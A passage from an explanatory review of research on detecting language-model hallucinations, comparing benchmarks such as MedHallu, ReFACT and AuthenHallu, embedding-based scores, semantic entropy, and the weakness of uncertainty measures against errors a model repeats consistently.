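Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, tested whole answers instead of single names. They took 10,000 questions about biomedical research, each with a correct answer. The model Qwen2.5-14B read each question, its correct answer and the research text behind it, then wrote a false answer that resembled the correct one and was almost the same length. Three other models saw both answers and had to pick the more accurate one. The false answer counted as "hard" if all three picked it, "medium" if two did and "easy" if only one did. If none did, it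 usually went back for rewriting.

The researchers then asked 14 models whether individual answers were false, and scored them by F1. This measure combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are really false:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends on the share of answers that are false. If half the answers in a test are false, flagging every answer gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

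The best F1 on hard items was 0.625, from GPT-4o. The table shows its scores and those of five other models, first without the research text and then with it:

| Model | Role in making the test | Easy | Hard | Hard, with the research text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.679 | 0.372 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | wrote the false answers | 0.773 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
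| GPT-4o mini | chose the hard items | 0.783 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Gemma-2-9B | chose the hard items | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | chose the hard items | 0.733 | 0.402 | 0.770 |

The drop in scores from easy to hard items is partly circular, because items were labelled "hard" when three models chose them over the truth, and the same three models were then tested on them. Their F1 fell by an average of 0.34 from easy to hard items, compared with 0.20 for the other eleven models. The difficulty therefore does carry over to models that had no part in the selection, though less strongly. But neither figure shows that closeness to the truth makes an item hard, because the labels record only that some models chose the falsehood, not why.

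Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how similar each group was to the correct answer. Groups that fooled the detectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 to the correct answer, compared with 0.696 for groups that did not. (Cosine similarity compares numerical versions of two texts, and the highest possible score is 1.) Word overlap with the correct answer was also slightly higher for the groups that fooled the detectors, at 0.358 against 0.319. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are so small that closeness to the truth, measured this way, explains little of why some false answers fool the detectors and others don't.

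Many of the "false answers" may not be fabrications. About 76% are classed as misunderstanding the question. In the paper's example, a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis gets the true but irrelevant reply that vitamin C is water-soluble and has a role in immune function. Another category covers incomplete answers, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" in response to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Qwen2-7B, an earlier Qwen model, caught 54% of the incomplete answers and 76.6% of those with invented methods or evidence. The paper concludes that subtle distortion is harder to detect than outright invention, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues. However, invented evidence makes up only 0.5% of the set, or about 50 answers. The paper's example of it, surgery with a "quantum-guided" technique and gold-infused grafts, is also closer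 to the Mona Lisa death than to an invented trial that a doctor might believe.

Providing the research text helped more than any difference between models. With it, GPT-4o's F1 on hard items rose from 0.625 to 0.811, and the gap between its easy and hard scores shrank from 0.22 to 0.14. The text was an ideal source because the correct answer came from it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found an even stronger effect with simple facts. An automated judge, supplied with retrieved passages, accepted 91.5% of genuine facts from Wikipedia but only 2.2% of 3,065 false versions, made by replacing the object of a fact with one that had the same relation to another subject. Without passages, the models in the KG-FPQ test accepted between 10% and 26% of similar replacements. The models and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but close falsehoods seem far easier to detect with the right source.

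### Finding one altered term in a scientific answer

The ReFACT benchmark of Wang and colleagues contains answers from a science forum with a claim reversed or a term swapped, so each false answer shares nearly all its words with the original. The researchers also showed models both versions side by side and asked which contained the error. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 on pairs, although seeing both should make the change easier to spot. The paper concludes that comparison is harder than independent judgement.

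The fall is probably smaller than it looks. For GPT-4o on the paired test, the paper lists a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.59. An ordinary F1 always lies between precision and recall, so the F1 of 0.53 must come from a different calculation, probably an average over two classes. Accuracy is safer to compare, and it fell only from 67% to 60%. It fell for six of the nine models and rose for three, including Gemma-3-12B, which went from 65% to 71%. GPT-4o would also get this combination of scores if it tended to choose the answer in one position, first or second, regardless of the text. If so, the paired test measured this bias as well as the model's ability to detect errors.

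Even so, 60% is poor when guessing would give 50%. With the two texts side by side, the difference is easy to find, but deciding whether "your DNA" or "your RNA" is correct takes knowledge of the subject that the text does not supply. Adding worked examples and asking the models to reason first did not help, and on single answers it lowered the scores of six of the seven open models.

When the models had to point to the error, they often marked the wrong place. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong guesses about swapped terms. About 61% were unrelated in meaning to the actual error, and these often picked out a prominent technical term or a general scientific phrase. GPT-4o located 66% of reversed claims but only 47% of swapped terms. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that subtler changes are harder to find, because the model has to mark a sentence for a reversed claim but only a word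 or short phrase for a swap, which is easier to miss.

ReFACT has no absurd errors for comparison, because the annotators removed altered answers that were incoherent or irrelevant. It shows that models are bad at catching plausible scientific errors, but not that they would do better with absurd ones.

### Why similar wording hides an error

Some detectors use only the positions that a sentence encoder assigns to the question and the answer, without judging the answer's content. Marín bases his classification on the same kind of program. Closeness can be calculated from these positions, which gives a reason to expect these detectors to miss some errors.

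Developers train encoders by moving the points for pairs of related texts closer together and spreading unrelated texts apart. Texts count as related if they share a topic, vocabulary and sentence pattern. Nothing in the procedure separates true answers from false ones, so "Sydney" ends up near "Canberra" as an answer to the question about Australia's capital.

Marín derives a different prediction for each of three kinds of error. The first formula applies to answers that should draw on a source document but ignore it. Such an answer tends to stay near the question, so he compares two angles:

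SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

Here q is the question, r is the reply and c is the source document. θ is the angle between two texts' points, measured from the centre of the space. SGI stands for "Semantic Grounding Index". If a reply lies 60 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the source, its SGI is 1.5, which suggests that it used the source. If the angles are reversed, the SGI is 0.67, and the reply probably just echoed the question.

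Confabulations, in Marín's sense of replies outside the region of plausible answers, need a formula that works without a source. It starts from the step that leads from the question to the reply, scaled to a length of 1:

δ(q, r) = (φ(r) − φ(q)) / ‖φ(r) − φ(q)‖

φ is the point that the encoder assigns to a text, and the double bars stand for length. Averaging these steps over many question-and-answer pairs that someone has verified, and scaling the result to a length of 1, gives a typical direction, μ. The score of a new reply is then

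Γ(q, r) = δ(q, r) · μ

The score is the cosine of the angle between the step from the question to the reply and the typical step from a question to a verified answer. If verified answers usually lie north of their questions, a reply to the north scores 1, one to the east scores 0 and one to the south scores −1. A low score suggests a confabulation.

Marín predicts that neither formula will work for factual errors within the frame, such as "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", because the steps from the question to the two answers are almost the same. He calls this a working hypothesis because there is no proof that it holds for every encoder.

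He tested the predictions on existing collections of errors and compared his scores with an entailment classifier, a program that judges whether one text follows from another. The AUROCs were:

| Kind of error | Test set | Marín's score | Entailment classifier | Plain similarity of question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the source | HaluEval | 0.805 (SGI) | 0.748 | 0.941 |
| Confabulation | ExpertQA | about 0.695 (Γ) | 0.452 | not reported |
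| Factual error within the frame | TruthfulQA | 0.535 (Γ) | 0.311 | 0.365 |

The results match the predictions. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, Γ did no better than guessing. The other two methods did worse than guessing. They tended to rate the misconception above the true answer, so a detector that worked this way would make a plausible falsehood look safer than the truth.

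TruthfulQA is not a clean test of the prediction, because its true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones. Marín trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it reached 0.731, which he attributes to this difference in style. Style could also explain why the other methods favoured the false answers. To isolate the effect of truth, a test would need answers that differ only in one fact, as the questions in KG-FPQ do.

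The classification is also hard to test, because nobody can calculate the boundary of the plausible region and so there is no independent way to decide whether an error is a confabulation before testing the detector on it. On a set of biographies written by GPT-3, Γ scored 0.131 below the entailment classifier. Marín attributes this to the set mixing confabulations with errors within the frame. He may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it categorizes errors by how well a method detects them.

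Better evidence comes from false answers that Marín collected himself. One person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, and he paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The detector chose whichever answer was closer to the question, so guessing would give 50%. It picked the correct answer 87.8% of the time in subjects where false answers tended to use words from a neighbouring topic. One such answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding. The rate was only 56.9% in technical subjects with fixed sentence patterns, where a false account of a database command could reuse almost every word of the correct one.

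This is direct evidence that similar wording hides errors from this type of detector. But an error can use very different vocabulary from the truth and still be plausible, like the CRISPR answer, which many readers would accept. The result also rests on the habits of one English speaker, and most of the nine subjects had fewer than 25 questions.

### Errors made to order and errors made by accident

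Most of these tests use errors that someone created on purpose. *Mycelium* sorts collections of errors by origin. In a "natural" collection, the errors arose while a model was doing an ordinary task. In a "semi-natural" one, researchers made errors more likely, for example by withholding the text needed to answer. In a "synthetic" one, such as KG-FPQ, MedHallu or ReFACT, they wrote or inserted the errors directly. *Mycelium* argues that a score describes a detector together with the collection used to test it, so good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, but it does not measure whether they do.

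Marín's data allow a partial measurement. HaluEval is a synthetic collection from 2023, for which ChatGPT was told to write false answers. Four encoders, using the same method of choosing the answer closer to the question, picked the correct answer in 88–97% of a sample from HaluEval but in only 69–78% of the pairs with human errors. The entailment classifier scored 57.5% on the human errors, barely above chance. Marín suggests that a model told to write something false leaves traces of the instruction in its text, and that a high score on HaluEval mainly reflects those traces.

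Another of his results weakens that explanation. He also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions. The detection rate was only 73–76%, about the same as for the human errors, so the instruction to write false answers can't by itself explain the high scores on HaluEval. A more likely cause is that HaluEval's false answers are very unlike its correct ones. With one encoder, the average similarity between false and correct answers was 0.11 for HaluEval, 0.72 for the human errors and 0.86 for Claude's. This supports the idea that closeness to the truth makes errors harder to detect, at least when the difference in similarity is as large as it is for HaluEval. Claude's errors were closer to the truth than the human errors but no harder to detect.

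*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the HaluEval questions without the ready-made false answers. Current open models answered questions from 17 datasets, including HaluEval, so the errors were the models' own. GPT-4o mini marked the answers against references. Four of the 16 detectors tested need only text, and three of those compare repeated answers to the same question. On the HaluEval questions, these four had an average AUROC of 0.63 for errors by Qwen3-8B and 0.75 for errors by Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the 0.941 that plain similarity had reached on the ready-made answers.

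This comparison is not controlled, because the detectors were different. But the two averages come from the same detectors and the same questions, and they still differ by 0.12 depending on which model made the mistakes. The four text-only detectors averaged between 0.62 and 0.70 for the four main models across all the question-answering datasets, and only 0.55 to 0.61 for summaries. Errors that models make by accident are clearly difficult to detect, though Li and colleagues did not sort the errors by plausibility.

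Even these answers came from test questions. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used conversations people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 replies from 400 conversations. Human annotators found errors in 251 of the replies (31.4%). Of these, 157 contradicted facts, but most of the others did not fit what the user had asked, so they are not necessarily fabrications.

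Six language models then judged the replies. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.639 and missed about 35% of the errors. A majority vote among several models did no better, which suggests that the models tend to miss the same errors.

Qwen3-32B's score on AuthenHallu is almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.625 on the hard items in MedHallu, but the two are not directly comparable because F1 depends on the share of answers that are false. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.48 on AuthenHallu, where 31.4% of replies contain errors, and 0.67 on a test in which half the answers are false. Qwen3-32B therefore did clearly better than flagging everything, whereas GPT-4o may have done slightly worse. The comparison cannot show whether natural errors are easier to detect than carefully selected synthetic ones.

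AuthenHallu is the closest of these tests to everyday use, but it probably contains few fabrications like the Liverpool talk. About 26% of the conversations in the original collection had names and other details blacked out to protect privacy, and Ren and colleagues excluded them all. That would have removed many of the conversations in which a chatbot made something up about a named person.

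## Why do uncertainty measures miss errors that a model repeats?

Uncertainty measures check an answer using the model that wrote it, whereas text-only detectors use only the answer's content or wording. They use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, prompt it to rate its confidence, or repeat the question and compare the answers. All these methods assume that a model without the relevant fact will be uncertain between alternative answers. It often is, and then even a convincing fabrication is easy to catch. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and an uncertainty measure cannot distinguish that from a consistently correct answer.

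The studies below therefore compare errors that a model repeats with errors that vary. This comparison does not show whether the repeated errors are also the plausible ones.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest measure is token probability, the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. Researchers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is about −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. A low average suggests an error, but it can also mean that there are many ways to word the same answer. A model that has learned where Lennon died may still divide its probability among "New York", "New York City" and "It was New York".

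Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence. Kim and colleagues had models add a confidence percentage to their answers on more than 9,000 questions. The models gave high percentages to their wrong answers and percentages near zero when they declined to answer, so the percentages added little information beyond the wording of the answers. A less direct method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true".

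Semantic entropy compares repeated answers. In the version of Farquhar and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. A program puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. It compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other.
3. It works out the share of the answers, p, that falls in each group. (A variant uses the model's own probabilities instead of counting.)
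4. It calculates the entropy of these shares.

The formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the "nat". Suppose someone asks a model on which day in 1972 John Lennon spoke at the University of Liverpool. Every possible date is wrong, because he spent that year in the United States. The ten answers might divide like this:

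| Date in the answer | Number of answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 9 May | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 21 October | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 3 February | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28 nats. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten answers name 14 March, even in different words, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

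The calculation uses only the sizes of the groups, not what the answers claim, so ten replies that Lennon died in the Mona Lisa would also score 0.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.687 for a probe, and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which does not group answers by meaning. These averages cover all wrong answers, including the repeated ones that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation. They conclude from semantic entropy's good result that varying errors must have been a large part of the total, at least for the 2023 models they tested.

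### When specific details help the detector

When a model hasn't learned a date, many dates are equally plausible, so it is unlikely to invent the same one twice. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, so the entropy of its answers was 1.10 nats. A reader who saw only one of those dates would have had no reason to doubt it.

In a more technical example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was wrong about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. Its main answer was that the protein inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR. Other answers gave it a role in the cell's internal skeleton, gene recombination or fat breakdown. Each answer is specific and would sound right to most non-biologists, but they can't all be right, and comparing them exposes the error even to a reader who knows no biology.

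A vaguer fabrication has fewer possible versions. If the question is whether Lennon returned to England after moving to New York, a model can only answer yes or no, so the entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Specific details can therefore make a fabrication easier for this type of detector to catch.

Uncertainty measures can also flag correct answers as errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Both are correct, but the year does not imply the exact date, so the program counted two meanings and flagged the answer as a likely error. Long answers are also harder to check because the program must first separate the many claims they contain.

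### Details that stay the same

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked the model LLaDA three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered "baseball" each time, but he is a footballer. They also asked Qwen2.5 7B three times for the language of the people whose main town was Anhaica. It answered Timucua each time, but the right answer is Apalachee. Both errors have a semantic entropy of 0 because each model repeated the same answer.

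Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this repetition harms each type of detector. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and SciQ, a collection of science questions. For each question they recorded the model's most likely answer and then sampled 15 more. A wrong answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning and as a varying error otherwise. Each detector then faced two tests, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only varying errors. Both contained the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, were:

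| Detector | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.899 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.927 | 0.792 |

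Semantic entropy had outperformed token probability and P(True), but it fell to no better than guessing. The other three models showed the same pattern. Across all four, scores fell by 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy, 0.15 to 0.23 for token probability, and 0.09 to 0.15 for P(True). Probes trained on the same question set had the smallest drop, 0.06 to 0.14, and still detected most self-consistent errors. Their scores fell further when they were trained on the other set, which is closer to how someone would use a probe in practice.

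### How much of the gap follows from the definition?

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's performance is less informative than it looks, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors by checking that 16 answers had the same meaning. Another ten answers will nearly always agree too, so these errors score about 0. The model's answers sometimes vary on questions it gets right, and those questions score higher than the errors. Suppose every self-consistent error scores 0 and 30% of the correct answers score above 0. If ties count as half, as they usually do, the AUROC is 0.35. This is probably why semantic entropy did worse than guessing in several of the tests, with a low of 0.363 for a Mistral model on SciQ.

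Token probability has a milder version of the same problem, since a model is unlikely to give the same answer 16 times unless that answer has a high probability. P(True) and the probes don't count how often answers agree, so their results are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect.

Darshan and colleagues examined this circularity directly. They sampled three answers per question from four models on three question sets, and divided the wrong answers into "ghost" errors, where at least two of the three answers matched, and "flickering" errors, where all three differed. Their standard for ghost errors is much looser than 16 matching answers. A detector based on disagreement between the short answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for ghost errors. The gap was between 0.35 and 0.46 within each combination of model and question set.

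But three answers can only agree in three ways:

| Pattern of answers | Group | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | ghost | 0 of 3 |
| Two match | ghost | 2 of 3 |
| None match | flickering | 3 of 3 |

The same pattern determines both an error's group and its score. The two quantities had a correlation between −0.94 and −1.00, so Darshan and colleagues treat the raw gap as a reflection of the method rather than evidence that ghosts are harder to detect.

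To get such evidence, they kept the groups and changed the score. The first new score measures how few words the three full responses share, and the second how far apart a sentence encoder places them. A third uses only one response. It works only for LLaDA and another of the four models, Dream, which are *diffusion* models. Instead of writing from left to right, they start with a blank answer and fill in the words over 128 steps. The researchers recorded when each word became fixed and how confident the model was just before. The gaps in AUROC between flickering errors and ghosts were:

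| Basis of the score | Gap |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between short answers | 0.35–0.46 |
| Different words in the full responses | 0.13–0.29 |
| Different meanings in the full responses | 0.08–0.26 |
| Steps in writing a single response (diffusion models only) | 0.04–0.16 |

The gaps based on words and meanings were positive in all 12 combinations of model and question set, and each is unlikely to be due to chance. But both scores measure how much the same three responses differ from one another, which is close to how the groups were defined. A further check with LLaDA used 18 responses to each of 150 questions, half to assign the groups and half to calculate the scores. The gap was about 0.3 on TriviaQA by either score, but on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works of varying fame, it was only 0.07 for words and 0.02 for meanings. Splitting the responses doesn't make the scores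 fully independent of the groups, because a question whose first nine answers agree will tend to have nine more that agree.

The single-response score avoids this problem because it does not rely on agreement. Its gaps for LLaDA were 0.09 to 0.12. Dream's varied more, and only one of the three was statistically significant, perhaps because the test had just 200 questions per set. The six gaps average about 0.10, as do the eight falls that Tan and colleagues measured for probes trained on the same question set. The methods and models are too different for the match to mean much, but both results suggest that repetition makes an error moderately harder to detect even for methods that do not rely on agreement. The single-response score still detected ghosts better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

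### Repetition depends on the model

A detector's overall score depends on how many of a model's errors are ghosts. Darshan and colleagues show that the two parts combine as a weighted average:

overall AUROC = g × (AUROC for ghosts) + (1 − g) × (AUROC for flickering errors)

Here g is the share of errors that are ghosts. On TriviaQA it was 77% for LLaDA and 30% for Dream. The disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.51 on ghosts for both models. On flickering errors, its AUROC was 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. The formula then gives an overall AUROC of 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream. The detector did no better on either kind of error with Dream, and it scores much higher overall only because Dream repeats fewer of its errors.

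Across the three question sets, ghosts made up 59–77% of errors for LLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B, 62–67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16–30% for Dream. A stricter rule, which matched two answers only if each implied the other, lowered the range for all four models to 7–56%.

LLaDA and Dream also behaved differently on identical questions. There were 347 questions that both got wrong. On 181 of them LLaDA repeated an answer and Dream did not, and on only 17 was it the other way round. Asked for the last, unfinished novel by Charles Dickens, LLaDA answered "Bleak House" three times. Dream gave "Tale of Our Time", "Bleak House" and "Dombey". (The right answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*.)

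Repeated errors seem to make up a higher proportion of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Part of the reason may be that some varying errors become repeated ones, since a larger model may give the same wrong answer each time where a smaller one would have given different answers. In either case, sampling catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. All nine models date from 2024, so we can't tell from these counts whether the trend has continued.

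Tan and colleagues do not know why models repeat some errors. They suggest that these errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced in later stages of training.

### Using a second model as a check

If repeated errors differ between models, one model may be able to catch another's. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this in a "cross-model probe". They gave the finished question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score combines the two probes:

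score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing which value worked best on separate data. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.792 to 0.866 on SciQ and from 0.792 to 0.847 on TriviaQA.

Some of this gain may come simply from using a more knowledgeable model. For the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the researchers compared four verifiers:

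| Verifier | Verifier alone | Combined with the original model (0.825 alone) | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the two large verifiers, the original model's hidden states added almost nothing. But the small verifiers also helped, even though each was less accurate alone than the original model. A different model therefore seems to supply evidence that the original model lacks. The small verifier from the other family helped slightly more than the one from the same family.

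Based on the figures for the verifier alone, customers who cannot see a commercial chatbot's hidden states could pass its answers to an open verifier model and examine the verifier's hidden states instead. The verifier only has to read each answer once, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

### Errors that no rephrasing corrects

Asking a question again in identical words tests only one kind of repetition. Kim and colleagues also vary the wording, using 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings. They call errors "semantic illusions" when some variant produces the right answer (*correctable*) and "confabulations" when none does (*uncorrectable*). They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect errors from some sign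 of uncertainty.

The researchers sorted the errors twice. The first time, all the instructions simply asked for a short answer. The second time, they added an instruction that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Errors with no correct answer but at least one admission of uncertainty went into a third group. The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the following shares on average:

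| Type of error | Share of errors, no "I don't know" option | Missed | Share of errors, with the option | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Correctable | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Uncertain | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

When the model had no option to admit uncertainty, the detectors missed uncorrectable errors slightly less often than correctable ones. Once the option was added, they missed half of the uncorrectable errors. The detectors saw only the original question, never the variants, so the option changed only which errors counted as uncorrectable. About nine-tenths of the original group were reclassified, mostly because the model admitted uncertainty when invited to. The rest were errors that the model asserted even when it could have declined.

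The 50.4% figure is uncertain because the seven detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for this group and 21 to 26 for the others. The group is also small. Uncorrectable errors that the detectors missed make up about 2% of all errors, compared with about 23% for missed correctable errors. Another phrasing could therefore have corrected most of the confident errors that these detectors missed.

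Correctable errors are hard to detect because the model only occasionally gives the right answer. For a typical correctable error, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. A detector that samples only the original wording could easily get the same wrong answer ten times. An error can therefore be both correctable in the sense of Kim and colleagues and self-consistent in the sense of Tan and colleagues.

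The detectors gave their highest average scores to the uncertain group, with and without the option. A test that counts these cases as hallucinations therefore overstates a detector's performance, because it includes errors that could have been found by asking the model. Of the signal types that Kim and colleagues compared, those from the model's wording were best at finding uncertain answers and worst at finding uncorrectable ones, for which signals from hidden states were best. Each comparison rests on only two to four methods.

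### Certain errors about facts the model has learned

A model may also be certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked models each question six times and kept the questions they answered correctly every time. When the researchers asked these questions again after a different introduction, such as a few sentences in which a child asks for help with a school project, the models answered some of them incorrectly.

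The researchers used three measures to decide which of these errors counted as certain: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the threshold.

A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested more kinds of introduction, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model and the introduction, models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. With the more natural introductions,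 models made 9–43% of such errors with certainty.

Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of errors in the base version of a Mistral model had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors in the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of errors was at least as high in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters as in one with 9 billion.

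These results could be due to chance, because no threshold separates right and wrong answers perfectly and some errors will always fall on the wrong side of it. The researchers reply that the high-certainty errors recur. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, for example, 27% of Llama's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA were common to two different introductions, compared with 4% for random selections of its errors of the same size. But its least certain errors also overlapped by 18%, so much of the recurrence is not specific to high-certainty errors, though these did recur more often than the least certain ones in every model tested.

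Some of the "errors" may also be correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples, one for each model:

| Question | Answer the researchers accept | Later answer | Probability of the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which publisher brought out the third Harry Potter novel? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| Which gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
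| Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| What is a random genetic change in a small population? | genetic drift | mutation | 0.49 |
| Who wrote the song "The Climb"? | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 |
| What is the measure of the number of species in an area? | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 |

Molly Parker did play the mother, in the 2018 remake of the series. "Species richness" is the usual ecological term for the number of species in an area, and fits the question better than "biodiversity". High certainty is appropriate for a correct answer, so mistakes like these in the answer key would inflate the share of errors made with certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 random errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct, so the problem may be rarer than the six examples suggest.

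In *HACK*, detectors based on certainty did well on errors in general but poorly on errors made with high certainty, as expected, since those errors were selected for that certainty. More usefully, probes did nearly as well on these errors as on the rest. However, the researchers provoked all the errors deliberately, and they note that errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

### Are repeated errors the plausible ones?

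An association strong enough to make a model repeat the same wrong answer may also be one that readers share. Masahito Noto's name is Japanese, and baseball is popular in Japan, so a person who had to guess his sport might also choose baseball. Someone who half-remembers "The Climb" is likely to think of Miley Cyrus, who sang it. If models learned their repeated errors from common misconceptions, many readers would hold the same false beliefs.

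Different models share few of these errors, which is evidence against misconceptions as the main cause. A widespread misconception should appear in the training text of most models, yet Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than one in ten of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model is five times the size and will have learned more of the right answers. The popularity of a question's subject does not explain the repetition either. When Darshan and colleagues tested whether it predicted which errors would be ghosts, the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

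Plausible errors can also vary more across samples than obvious ones. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 invented have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and a reader might accept any of them. When the same model counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times, it gave only two answers, both obviously wrong, so the entropy was at most 0.69 nats. A detector based on semantic entropy would therefore rate the obvious error as less likely to be wrong.

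The Dickens question shows even more clearly that repetition depends on the model and the question, while plausibility depends on the claim and the reader. LLaDA repeated the wrong answer "Bleak House", and Dream gave it as one of three varying answers. A reader would find the claim equally believable from either model, since the words are the same.

A few repeated "errors" are not claims. When Darshan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about the religion of St George's Cathedral, it replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it could not tell which was meant. This counted as a ghost because none of the replies contained the expected answer, "Greek Orthodox". Such cases made up no more than about 2% of the errors examined for LLaDA and Dream, but the researchers give no figure for Llama.

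None of these studies asked anyone how believable the errors were. Kim and colleagues come closest, but they use "plausibility" to mean confidence. A direct test would be to show readers a mix of unlabeled repeated and varying errors and ask them to rate how believable each one is. The wrong answers that Tan's and Darshan's teams collected would be enough to start with.

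## How well do internal probes detect invented names, dates and events?

Probes lost the least accuracy of the detectors that Tan and colleagues tested on repeated errors, but the tests used trivia and science questions with one short answer each. A fabrication like the Liverpool talk is more likely to appear in a long answer, surrounded by correct details. A detector has to score each name and date separately to catch it there.

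### Scoring every name and date in a long answer

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector of this kind in four steps:

1. They asked open models about science, history, famous people, research literature and court cases, and told them to include as many specific names, dates, places and numbers as possible.
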